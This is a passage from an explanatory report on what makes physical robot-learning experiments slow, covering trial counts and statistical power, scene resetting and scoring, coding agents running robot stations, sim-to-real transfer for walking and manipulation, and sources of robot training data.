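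The robot then runs its trials, which nobody can speed up much. One attempt at the apple task can take three minutes. A second robot halves the time needed for a batch of trials but doesn't make each trial shorter. The Toyota operators also had to watch the robot and stop it when it finished, got stuck or started doing something dangerous.

After each trial, somebody has to rebuild the scene. The operators saw the desired layout overlaid on the live camera view and moved the objects until the two matched. This worked well for flat objects but badly for tall ones, and people still misplaced or forgot objects. The hardest things to reset were cloth, food, liquids, crowded tables and anything irreversible, such as a sliced apple.

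A robot can do some of the resetting itself, but programming a reset is often almost as complicated as solving the task, according to *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a policy for several kinds of robot arm. RoboCat's developers partly avoided this problem by chaining tasks so that one ended where another began. For example, a robot that has just put an object into a bowl can practise taking it out.

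Breakages are less predictable. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told the Shanghai forum that one failure can destroy parts or even a whole robot. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts over time. A programmer can restore yesterday's code in seconds, but Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that this does not repair a damaged object.

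Finally, someone has to score the results. The Toyota operators answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of them. Automatic judges are faster but can be much less reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of thirteen such judges in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

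| Step | What can shorten it | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the policy | Faster computers, AI that writes code | Training |
| Change the hardware | Faster design | Delivery, assembly and checking |
| Calibrate | Automatic measuring routines | The movements needed to measure |
| Run trials | More robots | The length of each trial |
| Reset the scene | Learned reset routines | Moving the objects back |
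| Repair | Limits on force, spare parts | Mending things and letting motors cool |
| Score | Automatic judges | Checking that the judge is right |

### Changing the hardware

A new policy is a file, so a laboratory can copy it to all its robots in minutes. To change the gripper, the laboratory has to buy one for every arm, fit it, recalibrate the robot and perhaps record new examples. It then has to retest the old policy with the new gripper to know whether a change in results came from the software or the gripper. Luo and colleagues add that what a robot learned with one gripper may not work with another.

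The Toyota team made one such upgrade while it was still collecting data. It replaced the grippers, fingers and wrist cameras, and ran all its reported real-world tests on the new design. It stopped using two robot stations that had the old equipment. The team still trained on the old recordings, but two of the four simulated settings it used for evaluation still had the old robots in them.

AI now helps design hardware changes. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise programs) designed every robot. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The human researchers built and tested all the physical robots and judged from videos whether each one had worked.

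Researchers working on general intelligence can avoid most of this by buying a standard robot arm and not modifying it. The length of each development cycle then depends mainly on how many trials they need after each software change.

### How many trials does one comparison need?

Suppose the old policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the new one 85 per cent. In a short test, the old policy can easily score higher by luck. Statisticians usually ask for a 5 per cent significance level, which means the test would wrongly find a difference 5 per cent of the time if the policies were equally good. They also usually ask for 80 per cent power, which means the test would detect a real difference of the expected size 80 per cent of the time.

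If a and b are the two success rates, the number of trials needed for each policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With a = 0.80 and b = 0.85, the square bracket is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives a ratio of 115. Multiplying this by (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84 gives about 900 trials per policy. The two policies together need 1,800 trials, which take 60 robot-hours at two minutes each. One person working eight hours a day would need 7.5 working days.

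Bigger improvements are much easier to see:

| Old and new success rates | Trials per policy | Robot-hours for both, at two minutes a trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 | 60 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 | 13 |
| 80% and 95% | about 70 | 5 |

Early in a project, when a change may turn a robot that never works into one that sometimes does, a dozen trials may be enough to test it. Later changes each help only a little, so testing them takes longer.

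The same formula applies to software agents. One that succeeds 80 per cent of the time also needs about 900 trials for this comparison, and some of its tasks may take longer than two minutes. But its developers can run trials in parallel more cheaply than a robotics team can. They can rent more computers to run hundreds at once, and they can usually restore the starting state by copying some files.

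Trials can be fast in some physical jobs, such as production-line work, where the next part arrives without anyone having to reset the scene. AgiBot said its robots carried out nearly 65,000 operations on a factory line in six days, working more than ten hours a day, with 99.99 per cent success. That is a lot of data, but it all comes from one standardised process, and a researcher studying general intelligence would want data from many different jobs.

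### What careful evaluations cost

The Toyota study contains 1,800 real-world trials, the same number that the example needs for a single comparison. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition, across eight tasks. They didn't tell the operators which policy was running, and they shuffled the order so that changes such as a shift in the light would not favour one policy. The study has about 80 authors, although many of them worked on training, simulation or data collection.

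Fifty trials per policy is more than is usual in the field, but by the formula above it is enough to reliably detect only a large improvement, such as one from 50 to about 76 per cent. Success rates clearly separated the two kinds of policy on only two of five long, difficult tasks. When the researchers counted how many steps of each task the robot had completed, the difference was clear on four. Counting partial progress gets more information from each trial but requires more scoring.

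Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because the effects are small and the samples are too small to detect them reliably. If so, some laboratories finish their experimental cycles quickly only because they stop testing too soon. A team that does this will sometimes keep a harmful change and build on it.

After the evaluation, the Toyota researchers found that a mistake in their code had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Because of the cost, they didn't repeat the real-world tests and ran a smaller check in simulation instead. That check suggested that the error had made little difference under normal conditions and somewhat more in unfamiliar ones. The team had relied heavily on simulation from the start, running more than 47,000 simulated trials and 1,800 real ones.

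Several laboratories can also share the work. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues organised tests at seven universities that owned the same type of robot arm. In each test, an evaluator chose a task and a scene, ran two unidentified policies from nearly the same starting position and said which had done better. The evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies. To create a reference ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. At two minutes each, that is about 143 robot-hours.

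The simplest way to rank policies from such comparisons is to give each policy an ability score and assume that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Atreya and colleagues extended this model to account for task difficulty, because two failures at an impossible task are no evidence of which policy is better. Their rankings became good after about 100 comparisons, or 200 trials. They were also closer to the reference than rankings from a conventional evaluation with 44 trials per policy on a fixed set of 17 tasks.

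This is consistent with the figure of 1,800 trials, because roughly ranking seven policies is easier than measuring a gap of five percentage points between two of them. Evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, which makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, such as the camera angle. A developer who wants to know why a change helped still needs controlled trials.

### Robots that reset and score themselves

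Most of the human labour goes into watching, resetting and scoring, and the AutoEval system automates nearly all of it. To automate scoring, Zhou and colleagues took about 1,000 pictures of successes and failures in less than ten minutes and used them to adapt a model that processes images and text. To automate resetting, they recorded about 100 examples of a person steering the robot to put the scene back, and trained a policy on them. If the robot repeatedly fails to reset the scene or restart a motor, the system messages a person on call. Setting up a new task took one to three hours of human work.

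In one 24-hour run, a single arm completed about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took three minutes of human time, and that doing the same trials by hand would have taken a person about 16 hours. The success rates had a correlation of 0.94 with those from human evaluations.

AutoEval was slightly slower per trial than a person, but it works through the night. At 850 trials a day, one arm would need a little over two days for the comparison of 80 with 85 per cent, instead of a week and a half. If the arm never broke, its owner could make about 170 such comparisons a year. The claim that robot experiments are slow is therefore weaker than it was in Turing's or Etzioni's day, at least for simple jobs.

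The arm also has limits. In a separate test, the researchers evaluated the same policy nine times in a row, for a total of 450 trials over about 11 hours. Scores were steady for the first seven evaluations, then fell after about eight hours, apparently because the motors had overheated. If the researchers had switched to a new policy at that point, they might have blamed it for the drop. The team now rests the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. The arm costs less than $3,500, so a better one might last longer.

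The tasks were also easy to undo. The robot opened and closed a drawer, moved a plastic aubergine between a sink and a basket, and folded a cloth. Zhou and colleagues expect tasks to be harder to undo with mobile robots, because they can leave objects all over a room.

### Do AI coding agents shorten the cycle?

Coding agents can now write a robot's training code, read the logs and propose the next experiment. How much time this saves depends on how much of the cycle they can speed up. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate the benefit of speeding up part of a job, gives the answer:

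speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle that gets faster and s is how many times faster that share gets. Suppose, for illustration, that physical trials take 70 per cent of the time. An agent that made the other 30 per cent instant would make the whole cycle go 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast, so a ten-hour round would still take seven hours. If the agent made that 30 per cent ten times faster instead of instant, the whole cycle would still go 1.37 times as fast.

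If a team shared the trials among eight robots, the 70 per cent of the cycle spent on trials would go eight times faster, and the whole cycle would go 2.6 times faster. If programming were also instant, the whole cycle would go 11.4 times faster. Either measure alone leaves a large part of the cycle as slow as before, and a team without much money could not afford the extra robots.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, tried the combination by giving coding agents control of up to eight robot stations, each with two arms and its own computer. People first helped the agents build automatic resets and scoring for each task. The agents then worked without human help, reading the research literature, changing the training code, running the robots and copying successful ideas from one another. Limits on grip force kept bad attempts from breaking the equipment.

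With eight stations instead of one, the time to master pushing a T-shaped block onto a target fell from roughly five hours to two. The time for putting pins into narrow holes fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. These are short times for research that previously needed people beside the robot. The 2.5-fold speedup on the block task is close to the 2.6 in the illustration, but this may be a coincidence, because the agents were exploring different ideas rather than dividing up a fixed list of trials.

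The eight robots also spent a smaller share of their time moving than a single robot did. Each sat idle while its agent read logs, wrote code or waited for its language model, and agents in a larger team spent more time studying each other's work. So faster agents would speed up the project, even if the physical trials took just as long. The agents used models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may leave the robots idle for less time. The cost of the language models grew faster than the number of robots.

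Better agents do not remove the need for trials, either, and agents that produce ideas faster give the robots more to test. In one run on the pin task, the agents went through more than 70 ideas. The most useful added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate, while two later ones added 0.9 and 1.3 points as the rate approached 100 per cent. By the formula above, confirming a rise from 98 to 99 per cent takes about 2,300 trials per version, so the later gains could partly be luck.

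Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider review. They argue that writing programs for robots is becoming easy, but trustworthy evidence about what the programs do is still hard to get. The ENPIRE project's comparison with simulation supports this. All three coding agents tested solved the block task in a simulator, but two failed with the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials.

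The remaining option is for agents to do most of their experiments away from the robot. In *SimEX* (2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, coding agents practised in simulation and then needed only ten minutes with a real robot to learn jobs such as folding a towel and scanning a barcode.

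## How far can simulation replace the physical robot?

A simulated robot doesn't overheat or break its gripper, and a program can reset its surroundings instantly. It can practise faster than real time, and thousands of copies can practise together. If the policy it learns also works on a physical robot, a team can skip most of the slow physical trials. This move from simulation to a physical robot, called sim-to-real transfer, now works well for walking but much less reliably for handling objects.

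### Thousands of robots on one chip

A physics simulator tracks the position and velocity of every part of a robot. At each step it adds up the forces from the motors, gravity and contact with other objects, then calculates the new positions and velocities a few thousandths of a second later. A graphics processor can do this calculation on many sets of numbers in parallel, so it can simulate thousands of robots at once.

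Around 2021, the simulator Isaac Gym ran the physics and the learning on a single graphics processor. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) puts the speed-up at between 100 and 1,000 times. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, cites a test in which one processor simulated 16,384 robot hands at once, completing a total of 150,000 control steps a second. At 60 steps per simulated second, that is about 40 minutes of simulated practice every real second.

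The policies learn by reinforcement learning. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, give a fairly typical recipe for teaching a humanoid to walk:

1. The program places thousands of simulated robots on a mixture of flat and rough ground and gives each one a target speed and direction.
2. The policy, a small neural network, receives each robot's sensor readings and outputs a target position for each joint.
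3. The simulator moves every robot forward by one control step, often a fiftieth of a second.
4. The program scores the result. A robot earns reward for matching its target speed and staying upright, and loses some for jerky movements or crossed feet.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.
6. Robots that have fallen start again, and the loop returns to the second step.

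### Randomising the simulator

A policy trained in only one simulation tends to rely on details that are true only there. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces the differences between simulation and reality to four areas: how things move, what the sensors measure, how the motors respond and how the system is put together.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which each simulated robot gets a slightly different world. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation with friction between 70 and 130 per cent of the measured value and masses between 50 and 150 per cent. A policy that works across these ranges should also work at the real values, provided they fall within the ranges. Researchers also vary colours, lighting and camera positions for the same reason. A 2017 system described by He and Xu was trained only on artificial images with random textures and lighting, yet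 it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

Randomisation works better if the policy has a memory, because it can then adapt during a trial. OpenAI's researchers had not trained their policy to estimate a block's size, but after it had handled a block for five seconds, they could predict from its memory with 80 per cent accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

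Random variation can't fix every error in a simulator. In another study that He and Xu review, randomising the physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking. The researchers first had to build a better model of the robot's motors, which requires measurements on the real machine.

### OpenAI's robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's first experiment with the hand. The five-fingered hand had to turn a block in its palm to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 rotations.

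In a simulation without randomisation, the policy learned this from about three years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours. With full randomisation it needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Over ten trials each on the physical hand, the policy trained without randomisation managed a median of 0 rotations and the one trained with full randomisation managed 13. In simulation, the fully randomised policy's median was 50, the maximum.

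Some of the remaining failures came from things the simulator left out. An object's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand that the simulated hand didn't have. The researchers also tried a ball and never got more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they hadn't randomised anything to do with rolling. The hand kept breaking during the tests, and each repair could change how it behaved.

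A year later the same hand attempted a Rubik's cube, as Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. Training began in one fixed simulation, and a program widened the range of variation as the policy improved. Training lasted several months on 64 graphics processors and about 29,000 processor cores, and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

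In ten trials, the best policy completed the equivalent of a half-scrambled cube 60 per cent of the time and a fully scrambled one 20 per cent of the time. The cube in those trials had sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20 per cent and zero. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, and two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

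Akkaya and colleagues also reran the old block-turning policy and found that its median had fallen from 13 rotations to 2, presumably because they had since changed the physical setup. A team that trains in simulation therefore has to keep updating the simulator to match a robot that wears out and gets repaired.

OpenAI later closed its robotics team, but the method soon needed far less computing. Abuelsamen reports that Isaac Gym's developers reproduced the block-turning task in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

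### Walking in under a minute

Legged robots benefited most from the faster simulators. In 2022, according to He and Xu, researchers took under four minutes to train the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground and about twenty minutes to train it to walk on rough ground, and the policies worked on the physical robot.

Humanoids have more joints to control and fall over more easily. Seo and colleagues cut the training time for humanoids to 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. During training, the simulated robots had random masses, friction and control delays, and were pushed every five to ten seconds. The researchers then ran the policies on two kinds of physical humanoid, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. A G1 also performed a dance lasting more than two minutes, although training the dance policy took four graphics processors.

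In six days of work, the open-source project *nanoG1* cut the training time to a first full walk from 6.1 hours to 58.9 seconds on one graphics processor. Its developers wrote a simulator specialised for the G1 that ran 24 times faster, and they made the learning 16 times faster. Much of the last improvement came from penalising the policy for treating left and right differently. A run costs about 17 cents and uses 75 million control steps, which is about 17 days of walking at 50 steps a second. The policy moves only the legs, with the waist and arms fixed.

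The *nanoG1* model card includes code for running the policy on a physical G1 but reports no trial on one. The developers checked their simulator against MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. That comparison can catch programming mistakes, but not any inaccuracies that both simulators share in modeling the robot.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026) report an even shorter time in *XMimic and XSoma*. XSoma learned to walk on rough ground in about 46 seconds on four data-centre graphics processors. The policy trains mostly inside a neural network that predicts the simulated robot's next movement and runs about 65 times faster than the simulator. The reported time excludes start-up and preparing the program to run, which takes between 20 seconds and about three minutes. They have so far tested their policies only in simulation.

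| Humanoid walking policy | Training time | Graphics processors | Run on a physical robot? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seo and colleagues | 15 minutes | 1 | Yes |
| *nanoG1* | 58.9 seconds | 1 | No trial reported |
| XSoma, by Bohlinger and Peters | 2.5 minutes | 1 | No |
| XSoma, by Bohlinger and Peters | 46 seconds | 4 | No |

The times are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and so do the tests for when a task counts as learned. XSoma has a good chance of working on a real G1, since it learns the same task as the 15-minute recipe, with similar randomisation. But fifteen minutes is the fastest of these humanoid results that has been demonstrated on a physical robot.

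### Why hands are harder than legs

A walking robot touches the ground in only a few places, and the ground is much heavier than the robot. Small errors in the simulated forces therefore do little harm. Abuelsamen cites a comparison in which the choice of contact model hardly changed the speed of a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground.

A hand holding an object touches it in many places at once, and keeps touching it, with each contact close to slipping. The object is usually much lighter than the hand, which makes the forces harder to calculate accurately. In one older test, researchers closed a simulated hand around a capsule in four simulators and looked for the longest time step at which the capsule stayed in its grip. The answers differed by a factor of 500. (The researchers had written the simulator that did best.)

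Many simulators also let solid objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, as if their surfaces were springs. Whoever sets up the simulation chooses the stiffness of the springs, which determines how far a fingertip sinks into the object it holds. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 studies of learned hand control and found none that reported this depth for a fingertip in a loaded grasp.

Soft materials are also hard to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a cloth can bend anywhere, so the simulator has to track many points and the forces between them. Robot fingertips are often rubber, so even handling a hard object can involve soft contact. OpenAI's simulator treated the rubber fingertips as rigid.

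Touch sensors are hard to simulate as well. The ones in OpenAI's hand measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside each fingertip, and the reading also depended on the temperature, the air pressure and the shape of the contact. The researchers left these sensors out. Abuelsamen found that only eight of the 113 studies used touch sensors on the physical hand while the policy was running. Most of those eight used the reading only to tell whether the sensor was touching something, which is easier to simulate but discards most of the information.

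Measuring the real system helps, but *TDC* (2026) notes that simplified contact models can't fully capture real contact even after tuning. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that legged robots trained in simulation are widely used in industry, while the method has seen limited use for manipulation, and attributes the difference to touch sensors and motor models.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between simulation and reality is narrowing. *Dex-X* (2026) compared fingertip forces in simulation with those on a real hand and found similar timing and a similar division of force between the fingers, though the real readings were noisier. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained AI model to guide the randomisation. Across six tasks, its success rates in simulation and reality differed by an average of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 28.5 for ordinary randomisation.

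Researchers who work on robot hands are nevertheless moving towards training with human demonstrations. In Abuelsamen's collection, 13 of the 2023 studies used simulation for training and 4 used demonstrations. By 2025, 22 of 34 studies used demonstrations.

### Results on physical robots

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive transfer result for a humanoid handling objects. A G1 robot walked back and forth between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another, and succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials (92 per cent). On the same task, a person with over 1,000 hours of practice at teleoperation (steering a robot remotely) succeeded every time, and a beginner succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

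A "teacher" policy first learned the task using exact information about where everything was, which a real robot wouldn't have. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only camera images and the robot's own joint sensors. The student's training ran on 64 graphics processors and often failed with much less computing power. The researchers also recorded 200 demonstrations by people steering the simulated robot, and adjusted the simulated fingers to match measurements of the real ones. A small open project could not easily copy this, though this approach would need far fewer hours on a physical robot than learning there from scratch.

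*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares real training data with data from Genie Sim, AgiBot's simulation platform. All the policies started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained it further on recorded examples of each task. The simulated examples came partly from people steering virtual robots and partly from automatic motion planning. The table gives scores on a physical robot, where 1 is perfect.

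| Extra training examples | Select by colour | Recognise size | Grasp targets | Organise items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 real | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 500 simulated | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1,500 simulated | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

With equal numbers of examples, real data gave better results than simulated data on every task. With three times as much simulated data, simulated data did better on average, scoring 0.83 over eight tasks compared with 0.75 for real data. The whole lead came from the four tasks in the table, and results on the other four were almost equal.

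This result is good evidence that simulated examples can replace real ones when they are easy enough to produce in bulk, but weaker evidence that simulation can replace robots altogether, because π0.5 had already learned from real robot data. Yin and colleagues also didn't train on 1,500 real examples, which might have worked better still.

### Testing in simulation

A simulator can be useful for testing a policy even if the policy was trained elsewhere. Yin and colleagues scored 16 versions of their policies both in simulation and on the robot, and differences in the simulated scores accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the real ones. The two scores for a given version differed by 0.05 on average and by 0.13 at most. Some of this gap is due to chance, because they ran only 50 trials of each version in each setting.

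A simulator this accurate can separate good policies from bad ones, so a team can discard most of its failed ideas without running them on a robot. It would be less reliable for distinguishing a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 85 per cent, which takes 60 robot-hours on physical machines. Simulated and real success rates typically differ by five percentage points too, so the simulated comparison is only safe if the simulator's error is the same for both policies.

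Learned video models might eventually avoid some of the work of building simulators. Such a model trains on recordings and predicts what the camera will show after the robot makes a given movement, so nobody has to write equations for cloth or look up the friction of a sponge. But the video can look right while the physics is wrong. For example, a cup may stay in the gripper when a real one would have slipped, and a policy that practises in the model may learn to depend on the mistake. He and Xu recommend checking first whether a model gets the consequences of actions wrong, and they list the physical validation of these models as an open problem. For now, a team that tests policies in a video model still needs a real robot to check the results.

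### The case for a virtual body

Some researchers want to give a machine a simulated body without later transferring what it learns to a robot. Kiela and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment*, accept that human-level understanding of language depends on experience of acting in a world, so a machine should learn what "bumping into a wall" means by bumping into walls. But learning systems needed millions of examples even for narrow tasks, so Kiela and colleagues thought a physical robot might need much longer than a human lifetime to learn much language. A virtual agent can gain experience as fast as the computer can run the simulation.

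One proposal is to have people and artificial agents play video games together. The agents could learn from each other without a person supervising every step, and their mistakes would do no damage. Developers could start with a simple world and make it more complicated as the agents improved. At the highest of the proposal's six levels, agents with several goals would talk, plan and form strategies in a world they couldn't fully predict. Most work in 2016 had reached only the second level, where agents perform basic actions without direct access to the state of the world.

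The standard objection, which Etzioni and his co-authors made in 1994, is that a simulated world contains only what its makers put in. Kiela and colleagues concede much of this when they write that an agent's performance ceiling depends on the complexity of its environment. OpenAI's missing screw hole is a small example. A larger one is food spoilage, since an agent will never learn that milk goes sour in a simulated kitchen where nothing spoils.

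Agents trained in simulation can learn things its makers don't know, because simple rules can have consequences that nobody has worked out. OpenAI's robot hand learned several human grasps without any human examples. For precise grips it tended to use its little finger, probably because that finger had an extra joint. Policies trained in randomised simulations also handled some conditions they had not been trained on. In the Rubik's cube experiment, the hand could still turn several faces while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together.

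Other players, especially human ones, also add behavior that a game's programmers didn't write. Automatic generation can add variety too. Genie Sim uses a language model to build scenes from written descriptions and draws on 5,140 objects, but someone still has to specify each object's shape and physical properties.

How much the objection matters depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. To teach walking, a simulator has to model gravity, friction, motors and uneven ground, and engineers know how to do that. General intelligence draws on more facts about the world than anyone can write down. A simulated body could teach an agent to plan, explore and cooperate, but the agent would have to get much of its knowledge of the real world from text, images or real software.

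### Are robot experiments still slow?

Training in simulation is in one sense an admission that physical experiments are slow. Andrychowicz and colleagues did it because their method needed millions of samples, which a physical hand couldn't supply. But slowness is a weaker objection to robotics research if most of the experiments can run on a graphics processor.

Faster training does not shorten the tests on the physical robot. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team trains a policy, runs it on the robot, finds something the simulator got wrong, corrects the simulator and trains again. Suppose each round includes an hour of tests on the robot. Cutting training from 6.1 hours to one minute would then shorten the round from 7.1 hours to just over an hour. Training would be about 370 times faster, but the whole round only about seven times faster.

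Simulation solves most of the problem of slowness for walking, because a team can do several rounds of development in a day and needs the robot for only part of each one. It helps much less with handling objects, because the team also needs the physical robot to measure contacts, check close results and sometimes collect examples.

A project with little money could use simulation without owning a robot. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) is a free, open-source framework, and policies trained with it have worked on several physical machines, including two humanoids, a hand and an arm. This would be software research, with much of the speed that Etzioni wanted, but the agent would still have a body. So although the slowness of physical trials is a good reason for such a team not to buy a robot, it is a weak reason to rule out virtual bodies. It is much less clear whether a virtual body would bring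 the team any closer to general intelligence. The *nanoG1* policy, for example, has about 164,000 parameters and can only walk.

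## Can more robots and recordings of people supply the missing data?

Simulation is a poor substitute for real contact when a robot uses its hands, so developers need recordings of people or robots handling real objects. Language model developers had a much easier start, because people had already written vast amounts of text and put much of it on the internet. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist.

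Text also includes the correct answers needed for training. A model reads part of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with what the writer wrote. A robot's policy can learn in much the same way, by predicting the next movement from camera images and joint positions. But the program can correct the prediction only if somebody recorded the movements along with the images, and until recently few people had a reason to. Factories have used robots for decades, yet Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, points out that they save little of the data, and that most of their robots repeat jobs that hardly vary, such as welding.

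### Four ways to make robot data

During teleoperation, a computer records the robot's joint positions and camera images. The recording contains only movements that this robot can make, which is why the method is still common. But every hour of recording requires a robot and a trained operator. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of ALOHA, a low-cost station, at about $20,000 before wages. The operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work difficult. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. According to Dong, Danfei Xu, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, told the July 2026 Shanghai forum that teleoperation can miss important details of jobs such as kneading dough, picking up thin sheets or opening a door with an elbow.

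Robots can also practise alone. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, ran between 6 and 14 of Google's robot arms for two months and collected more than 800,000 attempts to grasp objects. A neural network trained on these attempts learned to predict from a camera image whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp. This method suits grasping much better than slicing apples, because a robot can pick up a dropped object again, but someone has to replace a sliced apple.

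A third option is for a person to do the job with a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper, fitted with sensors. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, favours this method because people stay nearly as dexterous as usual, the two grippers move identically, and the device can record force. The robot's arm still differs from a human arm, so it may not be able to reach everywhere the person did.

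The cheapest method is egocentric video, filmed from a person's own viewpoint with a head-mounted camera. Software estimates where the hand is in each frame and converts its pose into joint angles for a robot hand. Yi Yuqin's 2026 article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu describes a sewing-machine operator who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour (a little over a dollar) for wearing a camera during an ordinary shift. Preparing the footage for use can cost far more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan. Ma and colleagues are more optimistic because computers can automate most of the preparation.

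| Method | What it requires | Volume so far | Closeness to what the robot can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Over 10,000 hours at one company | Exact, but often clumsy |
| Robots practising alone | Robot time, repairs, automatic resets | 800,000 grasps in two months | Exact, including the failures |
| Hand-held or wearable devices | A device and a person's time | Over 500,000 hours at one company | Similar gripper, different arm |
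| First-person video | A camera, a person's time, processing | About a million hours at one company | Different hand, no record of force |

### From 800,000 grasps to a million hours

The robot arms in Google's 2016 project practised a single skill. For its RT-1 project, published in 2022, Google had people record about 130,000 demonstrations by teleoperating 13 robots over 17 months. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recordings of attempts from many laboratories, covering 22 types of robot. Ma and colleagues estimate that the collection totals only 2,000 to 3,000 hours, so the average recording lasts about nine seconds.

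| Collection | Year | Size | Who or what made the movements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's grasping arms | 2016 | 800,000 attempts | Robots practising alone |
| RT-1 | 2022 | About 130,000 demonstrations | Teleoperated robots |
| *Open X-Embodiment* | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 hours | Robots in many laboratories |
| π0 | 2024 | Over 10,000 hours | A private fleet of seven kinds of robot |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 hours | 100 teleoperated robots |
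| GEN-0 | 2025 | 270,000 hours | People wearing recording devices |
| GEN-1 | 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | People wearing recording devices |
| Dyna-2 | 2026 | 1,000,000 hours | People on video |

Data collections became much larger once developers stopped using robots to record them. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of real-world handling data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. One section was headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". When Generalist introduced GEN-1 the following April, it said the base versions of both models had trained on no robot data. The recordings came from cheap devices worn by people.

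Public collections of robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, even on a generous count, according to Ma and colleagues. By contrast, one public video collection, filmed by 14,228 factory workers wearing camera glasses, contains about 100,000 hours. NVIDIA has released another 100,000 hours with head and hand tracking (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*) and is keeping about 900,000 hours private. The startup Lightwheel has released a further 100,000 hours (Paxton, 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*).

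Much larger collections are coming. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people, Yi reports. If all of them took part, each would need to film only about 17 hours. The robot maker Figure pays people to film their housework through an app, and they have uploaded 37.5 million clips.

### What the extra data achieves

More recordings of people make robots better at using their hands. In *EgoScale*, which provides the most detailed evidence, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They then trained each model on demonstrations by a teleoperated robot and tested it on five tasks. The average task-completion score, out of 1, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

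The researchers also measured each model's error in predicting hand movements in videos it had not trained on. The error L fell steadily with the amount of video D:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues give D, the amount of data, in hours, but the formula then produces a negative error above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by about 0.002 each time the data doubles.

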